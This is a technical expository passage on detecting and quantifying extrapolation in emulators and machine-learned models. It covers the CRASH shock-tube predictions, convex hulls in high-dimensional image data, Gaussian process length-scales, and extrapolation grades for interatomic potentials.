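$$\hat{y}^F(x) = \hat{y}^M(x,\hat{u}) + \hat{b}(x), \qquad s_F^2(x) = s_M^2(x) + s_b^2(x) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

The emulator's variance $s_M^2$ depends on the simulator runs, and the discrepancy's variance $s_b^2$ depends on the physical tests. Neither includes uncertainty about $u$, as Gramacy and colleagues acknowledge. Far from the physical tests, $\hat{b}$ returns to zero, so the prediction is the calibrated simulator's output with an extra margin of uncertainty. The errors found inside the tested region determine the full width of that margin.

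How soon the margin reaches its full width depends on the discrepancy's length-scales, and the one for aspect ratio cannot be estimated from the CRASH data. All 20 tubes were round, so every length-scale for aspect ratio makes the measurements equally probable, and the modeller has to choose one without help from the data. Suppose the tests remove 90% of the variance of the discrepancy for a round tube under certain conditions. If the discrepancies of round and oval tubes have a correlation of $c$, and the correlations for separate inputs multiply, the tests remove a fraction $0.9c^2$ of the variance for an oval tube under the same conditions. With the correlation function used for the booster, a length-scale of 2 leaves 30% of the oval tube's variance, and a length-scale of 0.5 leaves 98%.

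Gramacy and colleagues gave the discrepancy only three inputs: laser energy, gas pressure and time. This is reasonable with 20 measurements, since the other inputs took at most two values. But leaving out aspect ratio has the same effect as giving it an infinite length-scale. The discrepancy's variance is then the same for an oval tube as for a round one, so it cannot be used to detect a change of shape.

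### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, examined the same difficulty in a machine simple enough to check by hand. Someone puts in an effort $x$ and the machine does an amount of work $y$. The simulator assumes $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows

$$y = \frac{0.65x}{1 + 0.05x}.$$

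The true efficiency is 0.65, which is the slope at very small efforts, where friction hardly matters. The measurements cover efforts up to 4, and the task is to predict the work at an effort of 6, where the true value is 3.0.

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives estimates of $\beta$ from an analysis without a discrepancy term, for measurements spread between 0.1 and 4. Multiplying each estimate and its standard deviation by 6 gives an interval for the machine's output at $x = 6$:

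| Measurements | Estimate of β (standard deviation) | 95% interval at x = 6 | Gap between interval and true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 3.03 to 3.71 | 0.03 |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 3.22 to 3.62 | 0.22 |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 3.28 to 3.57 | 0.28 |

With unlimited data, the estimate converges to 0.565 and the interval shrinks to the single value 3.39, which is 0.39 too high. Extra measurements make the analyst more certain of a wrong answer, and the narrow interval does not reveal the error.

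Adding a vague discrepancy term, a Gaussian process with mean zero, helps inside the tested range. Predictions at $x = 1.5$ are right and improve with more data. At $x = 6$ the interval is much wider. The prediction there is acceptable, but it does not improve with more data, and predictions get worse at larger efforts.

This happens because the data cannot separate the efficiency $\beta$ from the discrepancy. For any value of $\beta$, some discrepancy makes the model fit the measurements perfectly. If $\beta$ is 0.65, the discrepancy must be negative everywhere and reach −0.43 at $x = 4$, whereas if $\beta$ is 0.565, it can stay within about 0.1 of zero and change sign. A zero-mean process makes small discrepancies more probable, so it favours the wrong efficiency. The process also gives a poor idea of how large the error can become. The real machine falls below the frictionless line by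 at most 0.43 in the tested range, but by 0.9 at $x = 6$ and by 6.5 at $x = 20$.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan argue that only meaningful prior knowledge can resolve the confusion. For the machine, O'Hagan adds four facts that anyone who understands friction might supply. The discrepancy is zero at zero effort, its slope there is also zero, and it is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These facts should bring the estimated efficiency closer to the truth and help with extrapolation, though O'Hagan warns that extrapolation also needs good knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, and calls that "seriously challenging". All four facts concern efforts of 1.5 or less, so they show that friction reduces the machine's output but not by how much at efforts of 6 or 20.

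An engineer who knows the form of the loss can predict the work at a new effort from two exact measurements. If the machine follows $y = \beta x/(1 + cx)$ for some constant $c$, then $x/y$ is a straight line in $x$. Measurements at efforts of 2 and 4 give $x/y$ values of 1.692 and 1.846, so the value at an effort of 6 is 2.000 and the predicted work is exactly 3.0. This prediction is more accurate than the one made from 91 measurements with the wrong mechanism.

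### Predicting the oval tube

The CRASH team twice withheld the results of physical experiments until it had completed a first prediction. In the earlier exercise, the team extrapolated in time, using shock locations measured at 13, 14 and 16 nanoseconds to predict those at 20 and 26. The emulator's uncertainty stayed fairly small because the team had simulator runs at the later times, but the discrepancy's uncertainty became large. The measurements then fell inside even the narrower interval that left the discrepancy out. The wide interval was a reasonable warning, though it proved unnecessary. The discrepancy model's uncertainty could increase at later times because the physical tests had included several observation times.

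The team tested the oval tubes last, on 11 October 2012, and obtained 15 measurements of shock location from nine shots, all at 26 nanoseconds. The measurements ranged from 3,166 to 3,818 microns and averaged about 3,590, and each had an uncertainty of about 100 microns. For the advance predictions, the team had modelled the discrepancy in two ways, as the usual Gaussian process and as a random error whose variance grew with time, with similar results. Most of the measured shocks had travelled further than the upper end of the prediction intervals.

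The predicted and observed distributions overlapped, which had been the project's goal. According to the Center for Radiative Shock Hydrodynamics, the physicists on the team were satisfied and even impressed, but the statisticians were not. The statisticians had the better case if the interval was meant to express risk, because a 95% interval that misses most of the measurements is too narrow or in the wrong place.

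Gramacy and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict with their own version of the model. They compared four sets of predictions with the later oval-tube measurements and judged all four "quite accurate". The version that included a discrepancy and allowed for different length-scales matched best. They compared whole distributions, though, and do not report how many measurements fell inside a stated interval. Still, their result shows that the size of the miss depended both on the physics and on how the statisticians built the emulator and chose the settings.

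Neither analysis gave any sign beforehand that the predictions might be too low. The team's 95% intervals contained all the earlier round-tube measurements. Gramacy and colleagues left out each of the 20 measurements in turn and predicted it well from the rest, but these tests only predicted round tubes from other round tubes. They also found that aspect ratio had a negligible effect on the emulator's output, which reassured them that the oval-tube predictions would not be wildly different from those for round tubes. The finding supports that conclusion about the predictions, but it is weak evidence about real shocks, because a simulator that mishandles the effect of shape could show the same insensitivity.

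The team suspected the simulator's treatment of radiation. It used a *diffusion* approximation, in which radiation spreads somewhat as heat does, and which is known to send too much energy sideways. The extra energy would blow more material off the tube wall, and less momentum would get through the nozzle that joined the round entrance to the oval section. The simulated shock would then fall behind the real one. Measurements of the secondary shocks coming off the walls gave this explanation some support, but the project ended before the team completed a predictive analysis of them.

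The nozzle may have mattered more than the oval shape, although there were too few shots to be sure. In the team's earlier shot into a round tube with a nozzle, the shock reached 3,558 and 3,665 microns after 26 nanoseconds, close to the oval-tube average. In wide round tubes without a nozzle, it reached only 3,347 and 3,449 microns.

Modellers can quantify some of their uncertainty about a mechanism by running a second simulator with different physics. To study errors caused by the diffusion approximation, the CRASH team used a program that follows radiation in more detail. If two such programs gave very different results for an oval tube, modellers would have reason to widen the interval there, even without physical data. Similar results would be less informative, since both programs could contain the same error.

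Firing a shot into an oval tube was the more direct check. The team had fired some of these shots a year before the final experiment, mainly to learn how to make the targets, but did not use the data in the advance predictions. Without oval-tube measurements or a correction for the diffusion model's known faults, the statistical model had no basis for a warning about the oval shape, however many more simulations the team ran.

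## Photographs and digits that lie outside the hull of their training data

The booster's emulator had three inputs and the shock experiment had only a few more. An image classifier has 784 inputs for a handwritten digit from the standard test collection MNIST, 3,072 for a small colour photograph from the CIFAR collection, and 150,528 for a photograph from ImageNet at the usual size.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, checked how often new images from these collections fall inside the convex hull of the training images, and found that almost none do. They conclude that above about 100 dimensions a new sample practically never lies inside the hull, so even the best image classifiers must be extrapolating in this sense. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that extrapolation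 is unavoidable when data vary in many independent ways. If Balestriero and colleagues are right, a hull test on raw images would flag nearly every input, too often to be useful.

### How many images it takes to surround a new one

Nobody can draw a hull in hundreds of dimensions, but a computer can still test whether a point is inside it. A point $z$ is inside if it is a weighted average of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

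$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad y_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = 1.$$

*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) describes the search for such weights as a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

If $N$ training points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the chance that a new point from the same ball falls inside their hull is at most $N/2^d$. To prove this, we place the ball's centre at the origin and, for each training point $x_i$, consider the smaller ball that has the line from the origin to $x_i$ as a diameter. If $z$ lies outside all the smaller balls, then $z \cdot x_i < z \cdot z$ for every $i$. Any weighted average of the $x_i$ satisfies the same inequality, so it cannot equal $z$, and $z$ is outside the hull. The smaller balls therefore cover the whole hull. Each has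 a radius of at most 1/2, and so at most $2^{-d}$ of the large ball's volume. With 50,000 training points, the bound exceeds 1 at 15 dimensions and so gives no information, but it is about 1 in 21,000 at 30 dimensions and $4 \times 10^{-26}$ at 100.

Balestriero and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, which they state as a threshold. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull tends to 0 if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 1 if $N$ is above it. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The claim that the chance tends to 1 above the threshold cannot be right, because the upper bound $N/2^d$ on that chance still tends to 0 when $N = 2^{d/2}$. The number of points needed is at least of the order of $2^d$, which strengthens their conclusion.

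Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so experiments on them matter more than theory that assumes they do. Balestriero and colleagues reduced the number of pixels in each image by cropping it to a central patch or by blurring and shrinking the whole image. The share of test images inside the hull of the training data fell roughly exponentially as the number of pixels rose. It was negligible by 147 pixel values, which is 19% of the values in a digit image and less than 1% of those in an ImageNet photograph.

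They then tried feature space, using a network called ResNet18 that had learned from ImageNet and turns each image into 512 features. They kept 10, 20 or 30 features at random and measured the share of test images inside the hull:

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point inside the hull in all 512 features is also inside the hull in any subset of those features, so using the full set could lower these shares but not raise them.

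### Whether the hull is the right boundary

New points can fall outside the hull even when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. This answers a common objection, that images occupy only a small part of pixel space. Most combinations of pixels look like static, and the ones that look like digits may lie near a curved surface of low dimension, which researchers call a *manifold*. A circle is a simple example. It is one-dimensional because a single angle locates each point on it. The hull of any finite set of its points is a polygon that touches the circle only at those points, so every new point on the circle falls outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues found the same with a one-dimensional path that bends through many dimensions. How often new points fell inside the hull depended on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space containing the data, not on the dimension of the path.

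François Chollet, an AI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. If the data lie on a surface, interpolation should mean predicting between neighbours along that surface, so a new point between two training points on the circle counts as explored. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both accounts are probably right: most predictions fall outside the hull but close to the surface, and networks probably do badly once they leave the surface. Defining the explored region by the surface seems more useful for an alarm, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate the surface from the same training data.

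The choice of variables matters here as it did for Durand's propellers. Freeborn recounts an experiment by Gary Marcus in which a network learned to copy even numbers and then gave nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, but every even number ends in 0 in binary. For a network that reads binary digits, a final 1 is therefore outside even the box set by the range of each digit in the training data.

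In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the finding about feature space. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, the final internal representation before the output, most test samples lay inside the hull. Whether samples fall inside the hull evidently depends on the network and the layer. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, which matters more for an alarm.

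Hull membership has some value when the dimension is low enough for points to fall both inside and outside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 109 datasets and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.82 inside the hull to 0.78 outside for logistic regression, from 0.85 to 0.76 for support vector machines, and from 0.88 to 0.82 for random forests. These drops are too small to justify rejecting every prediction outside the hull.

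### Hulls as limits for an optimizer

Hulls are more popular in optimization, where a computer searches for the input with the best predicted output. The search can settle on a point far from the data, where the prediction is wrong. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) studies *validity domains*, constraints that keep the search near the data. One of its examples sets avocado prices in eight US regions. Without a validity domain, the optimizer set the price at the permitted maximum, $2.00, in seven regions and predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million. Keeping the prices inside the hull of past prices cut the prediction to $38.0 million. The profit either plan would have earned is unknown.

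Since the plain hull may be too strict in high dimension, Maragno and colleagues proposed an *enlarged hull*, which also includes every point within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the hull. Zhu and Burer tested this kind of margin on their own version of the hull, which they build from outputs as well as inputs. They used seven test functions with 2 to 10 inputs and set $\varepsilon$ to 5% or 10% of the diameter of the search box. The prediction error at the chosen optimum usually grew with the margin. On evenly spread samples of the Powell function, the median error as a percentage of the error under a simple box constraint was 9% with no margin, 44% with the 5% margin and 86% with the 10% margin.

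A fixed percentage also becomes more permissive as the number of inputs $d$ grows. A cube with sides of length 1 has a diameter of $\sqrt{d}$, so a 10% margin is 0.32 with 10 inputs, but with 100 inputs it is 1, the full length of a side.

### Distances in a cube with 600 dimensions

Any alarm based on nearness has this problem of scale. For two random points in the $d$-dimensional unit cube, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6, so the squared distance $h^2$ averages $d/6$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{7d/180}$, which is 68% of the average with 3 inputs but only 5% with 600. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) shows this concentration in a simulation with 10,000 points. With 600 inputs, nearly all pairs are between 9.5 and 10.5 apart, and hardly any point has a close neighbour.

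The effect on a Gaussian process emulator depends on the length-scale. With the correlation $\exp(-h^2/2\ell^2)$, two points at the average squared distance have these correlations:

| Inputs | Average squared distance | Correlation if ℓ = 1 | Correlation if ℓ² = d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 600 | 100 | about 10⁻²² | 0.92 |

With 600 inputs and $\ell = 1$, the emulator's variance falls below its maximum, $\sigma^2$, only very close to a run. To have a correlation of even 0.5 with a run, a point must lie within a distance of 1.18, which is a difference of about 5% of the range in a typical input. The alarm therefore goes off almost everywhere, and the prediction is just the overall average. Setting $\ell = 1$ assumes that the output can change almost completely when every input shifts by a tenth of its range.

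With $\ell^2 = d$, the variance gives almost no warning that a point is far from the data. No point in the cube is farther than $\sqrt{d}/2$ from the centre, so a single run at the centre leaves a variance of at most $0.22\sigma^2$ anywhere in the cube, however many inputs there are. An engineer who rejects predictions with a variance above $0.5\sigma^2$ would accept every point. This choice of $\ell$ assumes that the function is very nearly flat. When $d$ is large, about 92% of the model's prior variance belongs to a constant level, 7.7% to a linear trend and only 0.3% to curved terms.

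(Refitting $\sigma^2$ reduces the contrast at first. It rises to about twelve times the variance of the outputs, so with few runs the intervals are about as wide as under $\ell = 1$. But 1,200 random runs would settle most of the linear trend and bring the variance at a typical point below 1% of $\sigma^2$, even if the function had a sharp local feature that no run came near.)

The long length-scale can also hide a large departure in one input. If one of the 600 inputs moves to 10 and the others stay in range, the correlation with a typical run falls only from 0.92 to 0.85. Checking the range of each input would catch this.

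Maximum likelihood often fails to choose between the two settings. When the search for $\ell$ starts from a short length-scale, all the correlations are practically zero, so a small change in $\ell$ leaves the likelihood practically the same and the search has no slope to follow. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) avoids this by starting every length-scale at $\sqrt{d}$. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, instead use a prior that favours longer length-scales as $d$ grows. Both changes greatly improved Bayesian optimization, in which an emulator guides the search for the best output. *BO-Arena* (2026) calls the scaled prior arguably the simplest solution so far.

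The scaling has limits. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out that length-scales growing faster than $\sqrt{d}$ would eventually leave only constant functions. According to *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025), whether the scaled prior fits depends on the function, since a function that varies quickly needs a short length-scale. An emulator can also lead a search to good designs without a reliable variance, so success in optimization is weak evidence that the variance works as an alarm.

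### A climate model with 21 parameters

Regier and Stark (2013), in *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, avoid choosing a length-scale. They assume only that the output is nowhere steeper than the existing runs show. Let $\hat{K}$ be the steepest slope between any two runs. A run at $x$ with output $f(x)$ then limits the output at another point $w$ to

$$f(x) - \hat{K}\,d(x,w) \;\le\; f(w) \;\le\; f(x) + \hat{K}\,d(x,w),$$

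where $d(x,w)$ is the distance between the points. Combining the limits from all the runs gives a lowest and a highest possible output at $w$, and half the gap between them is the smallest worst-case error that any emulator can have there. If two runs one unit apart both returned 5 and $\hat{K}$ is 2, the output halfway between them could be anything from 4 to 6. The best prediction is 5, and it could be wrong by 1. Even this is optimistic, because the true function may be steeper somewhere than the runs reveal.

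Regier and Stark applied the method to the Community Atmosphere Model, a climate simulator, with 21 adjustable parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. They had 1,154 runs, each taking several days on a supercomputer. The output was the average heat radiation flowing upward from the Earth. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 1% of $\hat{K}$ could take at least $10^{43}$ further runs, and even 50% could take more than $10^8$. The 1,154 runs did not guarantee a smaller maximum error than a single run at the centre of the parameter range would have. Yet after that single run, an emulator with $\ell^2 = d$ would give a low variance throughout the range.

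These are worst cases, and the errors on actual runs were much smaller. A Gaussian process fitted to about a tenth of the runs had an average error of 1.03 on the other 1,043 and a largest error of 6.73, compared with a worst-case bound of 20.95. Regier and Stark reply that the range has $2^{21}$ corners, about 2 million, and that every test run was far from many of them. The lower bound on the number of further runs also depends on the accuracy needed, and falls from an astronomical number to one if an error of 8% of the typical output is acceptable.

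The number of inputs alone does not determine how large the error is. Regier and Stark also tried a simple cone-shaped function of 21 inputs, for which 43 well-placed runs halved the worst-case error. A Gaussian process fitted to those runs had an average error of 0.02 over 100,000 random points, but its error was 0.38 at the point where every input is 0.6, larger than at any of the random points.

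### Functions smooth enough to extrapolate

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (*Into the Danger Zone*, September 2026) reach a far more hopeful result by assuming much more about the function. Their training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, and new inputs can lie anywhere in a wider box that extends from $-\omega_i$ to $\omega_i$ in coordinate $i$. They prove that for some functions the largest error in the wider box shrinks as a power of the number of samples, even when the inputs have infinitely many coordinates.

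The function must be *holomorphic*, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, even when the inputs are complex numbers. This rules out kinks and jumps. The function must also stay holomorphic and bounded some way beyond the training range. Adcock and colleagues specify how far with a number $b_i$ for each input and an overall limit $\varepsilon$. The function must remain holomorphic on any region that extends a distance $s_i$ past ±1 in each input $i$, as long as $\sum_i b_i s_i \le \varepsilon$. A small $b_i$ means that the function is very smooth in input $i$.

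Extrapolation to the wider box uses up some of this budget. For a chosen $p$ between 0 and 1, let $r_i = \left(\omega_i + \sqrt{\omega_i^2 - 1}\right)^{2/p - 1}$. The theorem requires

$$\sum_i b_i (r_i - 1) < \varepsilon,$$

and the products $b_i r_i$ must also shrink fast enough along the list of inputs for the sum of their $p$-th powers to be finite. (Strictly, this must hold after each product has been replaced by the largest one from that position onward.) With $m$ noise-free samples, the error is then at most a constant times $(m/\log^4 m)^{1 - 1/p}$. A smaller $p$ gives faster learning but makes both conditions harder to meet.

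If every side of the box widens by the same factor and the conditions hold, the error shrinks at the same rate as inside the training range. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". The effect comes from the increasing smoothness of later inputs, so adding inputs alone would not produce it.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the box widens. For one of their test functions, with 32 inputs, their formula implies (ignoring logarithms) that halving the error takes about 5 times as many samples when each side is 10% wider, and about 110 times as many when it is 20% wider. There is no guarantee beyond 34%, but in their experiments the error kept falling even with sides 80% wider. With more data, neural networks also improved outside the training range, though more slowly than inside it. On a seven-input model of a piston, the error fell roughly as $m^{-0.44}$ inside the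 range and as $m^{-0.21}$ in a box 40% wider.

This does not contradict Regier and Stark, because a function with only a limit on its steepness can turn up or down anywhere between the runs, whereas a holomorphic function cannot change in one place without changing elsewhere. But no finite set of samples can confirm that a function is holomorphic, and Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that $b_i$ and $\varepsilon$ are usually unknown. Their proofs also use specially constructed networks and require the user to know the size of the wider box in advance. The booster's lift would be a difficult case, because the sharp ridge at Mach 1 leaves little room to extend beyond the supersonic data.

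## Simulated atoms that drift away from the training configurations

In a simulation of moving atoms, the model's output determines the next input, unlike in the earlier cases, where a person or an optimizer chose it. A small error can therefore lead the simulation into arrangements of atoms that the model's training data never covered.

*Molecular dynamics* simulates how atoms move. The computer calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step (about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces, usually through an approximation called density functional theory, but the calculations are so slow that simulations are typically limited to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a fast substitute fitted to quantum calculations. It computes an energy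 for each atom from the positions of the neighbours within a cutoff of perhaps 5 or 6 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) and adds up the energies. The slope of the total energy gives the forces.

The potential returns an energy and forces for any arrangement of atoms, even an impossible one. The common check that total energy stays constant does not detect wrong predictions, because the forces match the slope of the predicted energy even where that energy is wrong. The errors may also be confined to a few atoms near a crack or a missing atom, in which case averages that include thousands of ordinary atoms still look normal.

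*Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials* (Podryabinkin and Shapeev, 2016) illustrates the danger with a single moving particle. Its true energy at position $x$ is $x^2 + x^3e^{-x^2/2}$, and the model is $\theta_1x^2 + \theta_2x^3$. Fitted to the positions the particle normally visits, the model becomes $0.93x^2 + 0.21x^3$, with a typical error of only 0.25. But near $x = -3$, where the particle hardly ever goes, the predicted energy peaks at 2.7, while the true energy is about 8.7 and still rising. Beyond the peak, the predicted energy falls without limit. With a thermal energy of about 1, the simulated particle will eventually cross this false barrier and never return.

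The same thing happened in their simulations of 128 lithium atoms at the melting temperature, which used a potential trained on a fixed dataset. About every 15 picoseconds, the atoms collapsed into an arrangement with some less than 1 Å apart.

### The extrapolation grade

Podryabinkin and Shapeev's alarm applies most simply to a potential that is linear in its parameters. The energy of a configuration $x$ (an arrangement of atoms) is then

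$$E(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \theta_j\, b_j(x),$$

where the $b_j$ are fixed functions of the atoms' positions. The lithium tests used 100 of them. As far as the energy is concerned, the row of numbers $b(x) = (b_1(x), \dots, b_m(x))$ describes the configuration completely.

Determining $m$ parameters takes $m$ configurations, whose rows form a square matrix $A$. If the quantum energies contain random errors, the uncertainty in the fitted parameters fills a volume proportional to $1/|\det A|$, so the best rows are those that maximise $|\det A|$. Statisticians call this criterion *D-optimality*. Since $|\det A|$ is also the volume of the slanted box that the rows span, the criterion favours configurations that differ from one another as much as possible.

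The next step is to write the row of a new configuration $x^*$ as a combination of the chosen rows:

$$b(x^*) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} C_k\, b(x_k), \qquad C = b(x^*)\,A^{-1}.$$

Because the model is linear, the predicted energy is the same combination of the chosen configurations' energies, $E(x^*) = \sum_k C_k E(x_k)$. The *extrapolation grade* is the largest coefficient in absolute value:

$$\gamma(x^*) = \max_k |C_k|.$$

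If $\gamma$ is at most 1, the prediction doesn't magnify any single energy. The coefficient $C_k$ is also the factor by which the determinant changes when the new row replaces row $k$ of $A$, because the determinant is linear in each row and is zero when two rows are equal. So a grade above 1 means that the new configuration would enlarge the box.

As an example, suppose three training configurations have the rows (4, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The pair (4, 1) and (1, 3) has the largest determinant in absolute value, 11, while the other pairs have 6 and 4. A new configuration with the row (6, 7) equals (4, 1) plus two times (1, 3), so its grade is 2. Any error in the energy of (1, 3) is doubled in the prediction. Replacing (1, 3) with (6, 7) would raise the determinant from 11 to 22.

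The points with a grade of at most 1 form a parallelogram with corners at (5, 4), (3, −2), (−5, −4) and (−3, 2). This is a generous definition of the explored region, since (3, −2) counts as explored even though no training row contains a negative number.

Hodapp and Anciaux (2026), in *AutoPot*, give the customary thresholds, which they credit to Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020), in *The MLIP package*:

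| Grade | Customary reading |
|---|---|
| up to 1 | interpolation |
| 1 to 2 | accurate extrapolation |
| 2 to 10 | still reliable extrapolation |
| above 10 | risky extrapolation |

Hodapp and Anciaux add that $\gamma$ is not necessarily a good measure of the true error. In the single-particle example, D-optimality selects the two ends of the range from −4 to 4, and the fit through them is almost exactly $x^2$. This fit removes the false barrier but misses the bump in the true energy. Its error is about 1.2 near $x = 1.7$, where the grade is only 0.13, but 0.04 at $x = 5$, where the grade is 1.76. The grade measures how firmly the data determine the prediction under the chosen formula, and this formula has no term that could produce the bump.

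### Learning while the simulation runs

A program can compute $\gamma$ from the atoms' positions alone, without a quantum calculation. In Podryabinkin and Shapeev's scheme, it does this at every step of the simulation. The simulation uses the fast potential until $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold. The program then runs a quantum calculation on that configuration, adds the result to the training set, refits the potential and continues the simulation. Machine learning researchers call this *active learning*, because the model's uncertainty determines which data to collect.

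Newer versions often use two thresholds. AutoPot's procedure saves configurations that exceed the lower threshold for later training and stops the simulation when one exceeds the upper threshold. It then goes through the saved configurations several times, lowering the threshold each time, to select the most extreme ones first. Adding one of these to the training set often brings many similar ones below the threshold, so fewer quantum calculations are needed.

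In the lithium tests, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cut the number of quantum calculations from 3,712 to 873, and a threshold of 11 cut it to 397. The typical force error stayed at about 0.016 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), roughly 5% of a typical force, although the largest error rose from 0.13 to 0.31 eV/Å. The grade tracked the error reasonably well. In 95% of the configurations, the force error in eV/Å was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade.

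Active learning improved stability most. Adding a configuration every 100 steps, whether or not it was new, extended the usual time to failure from 15 to 150 picoseconds and required 1,500 extra quantum calculations. Using the grade to decide when to run a calculation reduced the number of extra calculations to about 50, and the simulation ran for half a microsecond, over 3,000 times as long, without a failure. Failure meant that two atoms came closer than 1.5 Å, so the test shows that the simulation remained physically possible but is weaker evidence that it was accurate.

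In another test, Podryabinkin and Shapeev raised the temperature from 450 to 900 kelvin without giving the algorithm the new temperature. The lithium melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and most of the new quantum calculations came in the next 100. These were needed because a potential trained only on the solid at 300 kelvin had a force error of 12.1 eV/Å on the liquid. A potential trained on configurations from the 900-kelvin run had an error of only 0.062 eV/Å on the liquid, but its error on the 300-kelvin solid was 0.030 eV/Å, compared with 0.016 for the potential trained on the solid.

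### Gaps between different kinds of training data

Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, compared $\gamma$ with ensembles on tungsten. They trained potentials on stretched crystals and simple defects, then tested them on more complicated defects. An ensemble of six potentials raised an alarm when their predictions differed by more than a threshold derived from the training errors.

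The grade flagged over 99% of the test configurations, while the ensemble flagged about 84% when it compared forces and about 67% when it compared energies. These percentages don't account for false alarms, so a method that flagged every configuration would score 100%. For single atoms the gap was smaller, with the grade flagging 64% and the ensemble 55%. Both methods accepted some atoms with force errors of up to 1 eV/Å and flagged others with errors of 0.05 eV/Å. The grade also needs a detailed description of the atoms. With a crude potential of 15 functions instead of 945, it flagged only about 5% of atoms.

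Both methods did much worse when the training data mixed two kinds of structure. Shuang and colleagues trained on 30 stretched perfect crystals and 30 small tungsten spheres surrounded by vacuum, then tested on configurations with defects that resembled neither, so both methods should have flagged every configuration. The grade flagged 75.4% of the configurations but only 10% of the atoms, and the ensemble flagged 0.076% of the configurations.

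The ensemble failed because its threshold was based on all the training errors, and the large errors at the spheres' surfaces made it far too high for anything else. The grade failed because D-optimality keeps only the most extreme rows, and the surface atoms stretched the box so far that it included large empty spaces between the spheres and the crystals. Shuang and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with three separate clusters of data. A point between the clusters had a grade of 0.76 when they pooled the data, but at least 2.34 when they compared it with each cluster separately. They therefore propose computing a grade for each cluster and using the smallest.

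Active learning alone can create this problem. When an unfamiliar atom appears in a large simulation, the usual software cuts out a ball of atoms around it, surrounds the ball with vacuum and sends it for a quantum calculation. The cut leaves artificial surface atoms, which enter the training set and enlarge the box, making the grade less sensitive to new arrangements inside the solid. One remedy is to add only the central atom of each ball to the data that define the box.

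A density estimate avoids the box altogether. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, apply one to models that predict a property of a material, such as the strength of a steel, from a list of features. They put a small bump of fixed width on each training point and add up the bumps to get a density $K(x)$. The dissimilarity of a new material is

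$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{K(x)}{\max_i K(x_i)},$$

where the maximum is over the training points $x_i$. It is 0 where the training data are densest and exactly 1 where no bump reaches. A gap counts as unexplored whatever its shape.

The cutoff for $d$ depends on what "inside the domain" means, and Schultz and colleagues tried four definitions: the material is chemically similar to the training data, an individual prediction beats guessing the average, a group of predictions does so, or the model's uncertainty estimates are realistic for a group. The density separated steels from chemically unrelated materials almost perfectly. It was also nearly perfect at identifying groups of bad predictions in most of their tests, but much less reliable for individual ones. For three of the four kinds of model they trained on superconductors, the best cutoff accepted every material. Low density is therefore better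 evidence that predictions in a region are bad on average than that a particular prediction is wrong. The density would probably be less informative with hundreds of features, because the distances between points are then nearly all alike.

### A hundred carbon potentials that agree on the wrong answer

Ensembles are popular partly because they work with any kind of potential, including neural networks with no convenient rows $b(x)$. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested four ways of building them, with 100 models in each ensemble:

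- *Bootstrap*: train each network on a different random resample of the data.
- *Dropout*: train one network, then switch off a different random subset of its nodes for each prediction.
- *Random initialization*: train each network on the same data from a different random start.
- *Snapshot*: save copies of one network at intervals during its training.

The dataset contained 4,788 configurations of graphene (a single sheet of carbon atoms), double-layer graphene, graphite and diamond. All four ensembles predicted energies and forces similarly well on held-out configurations.

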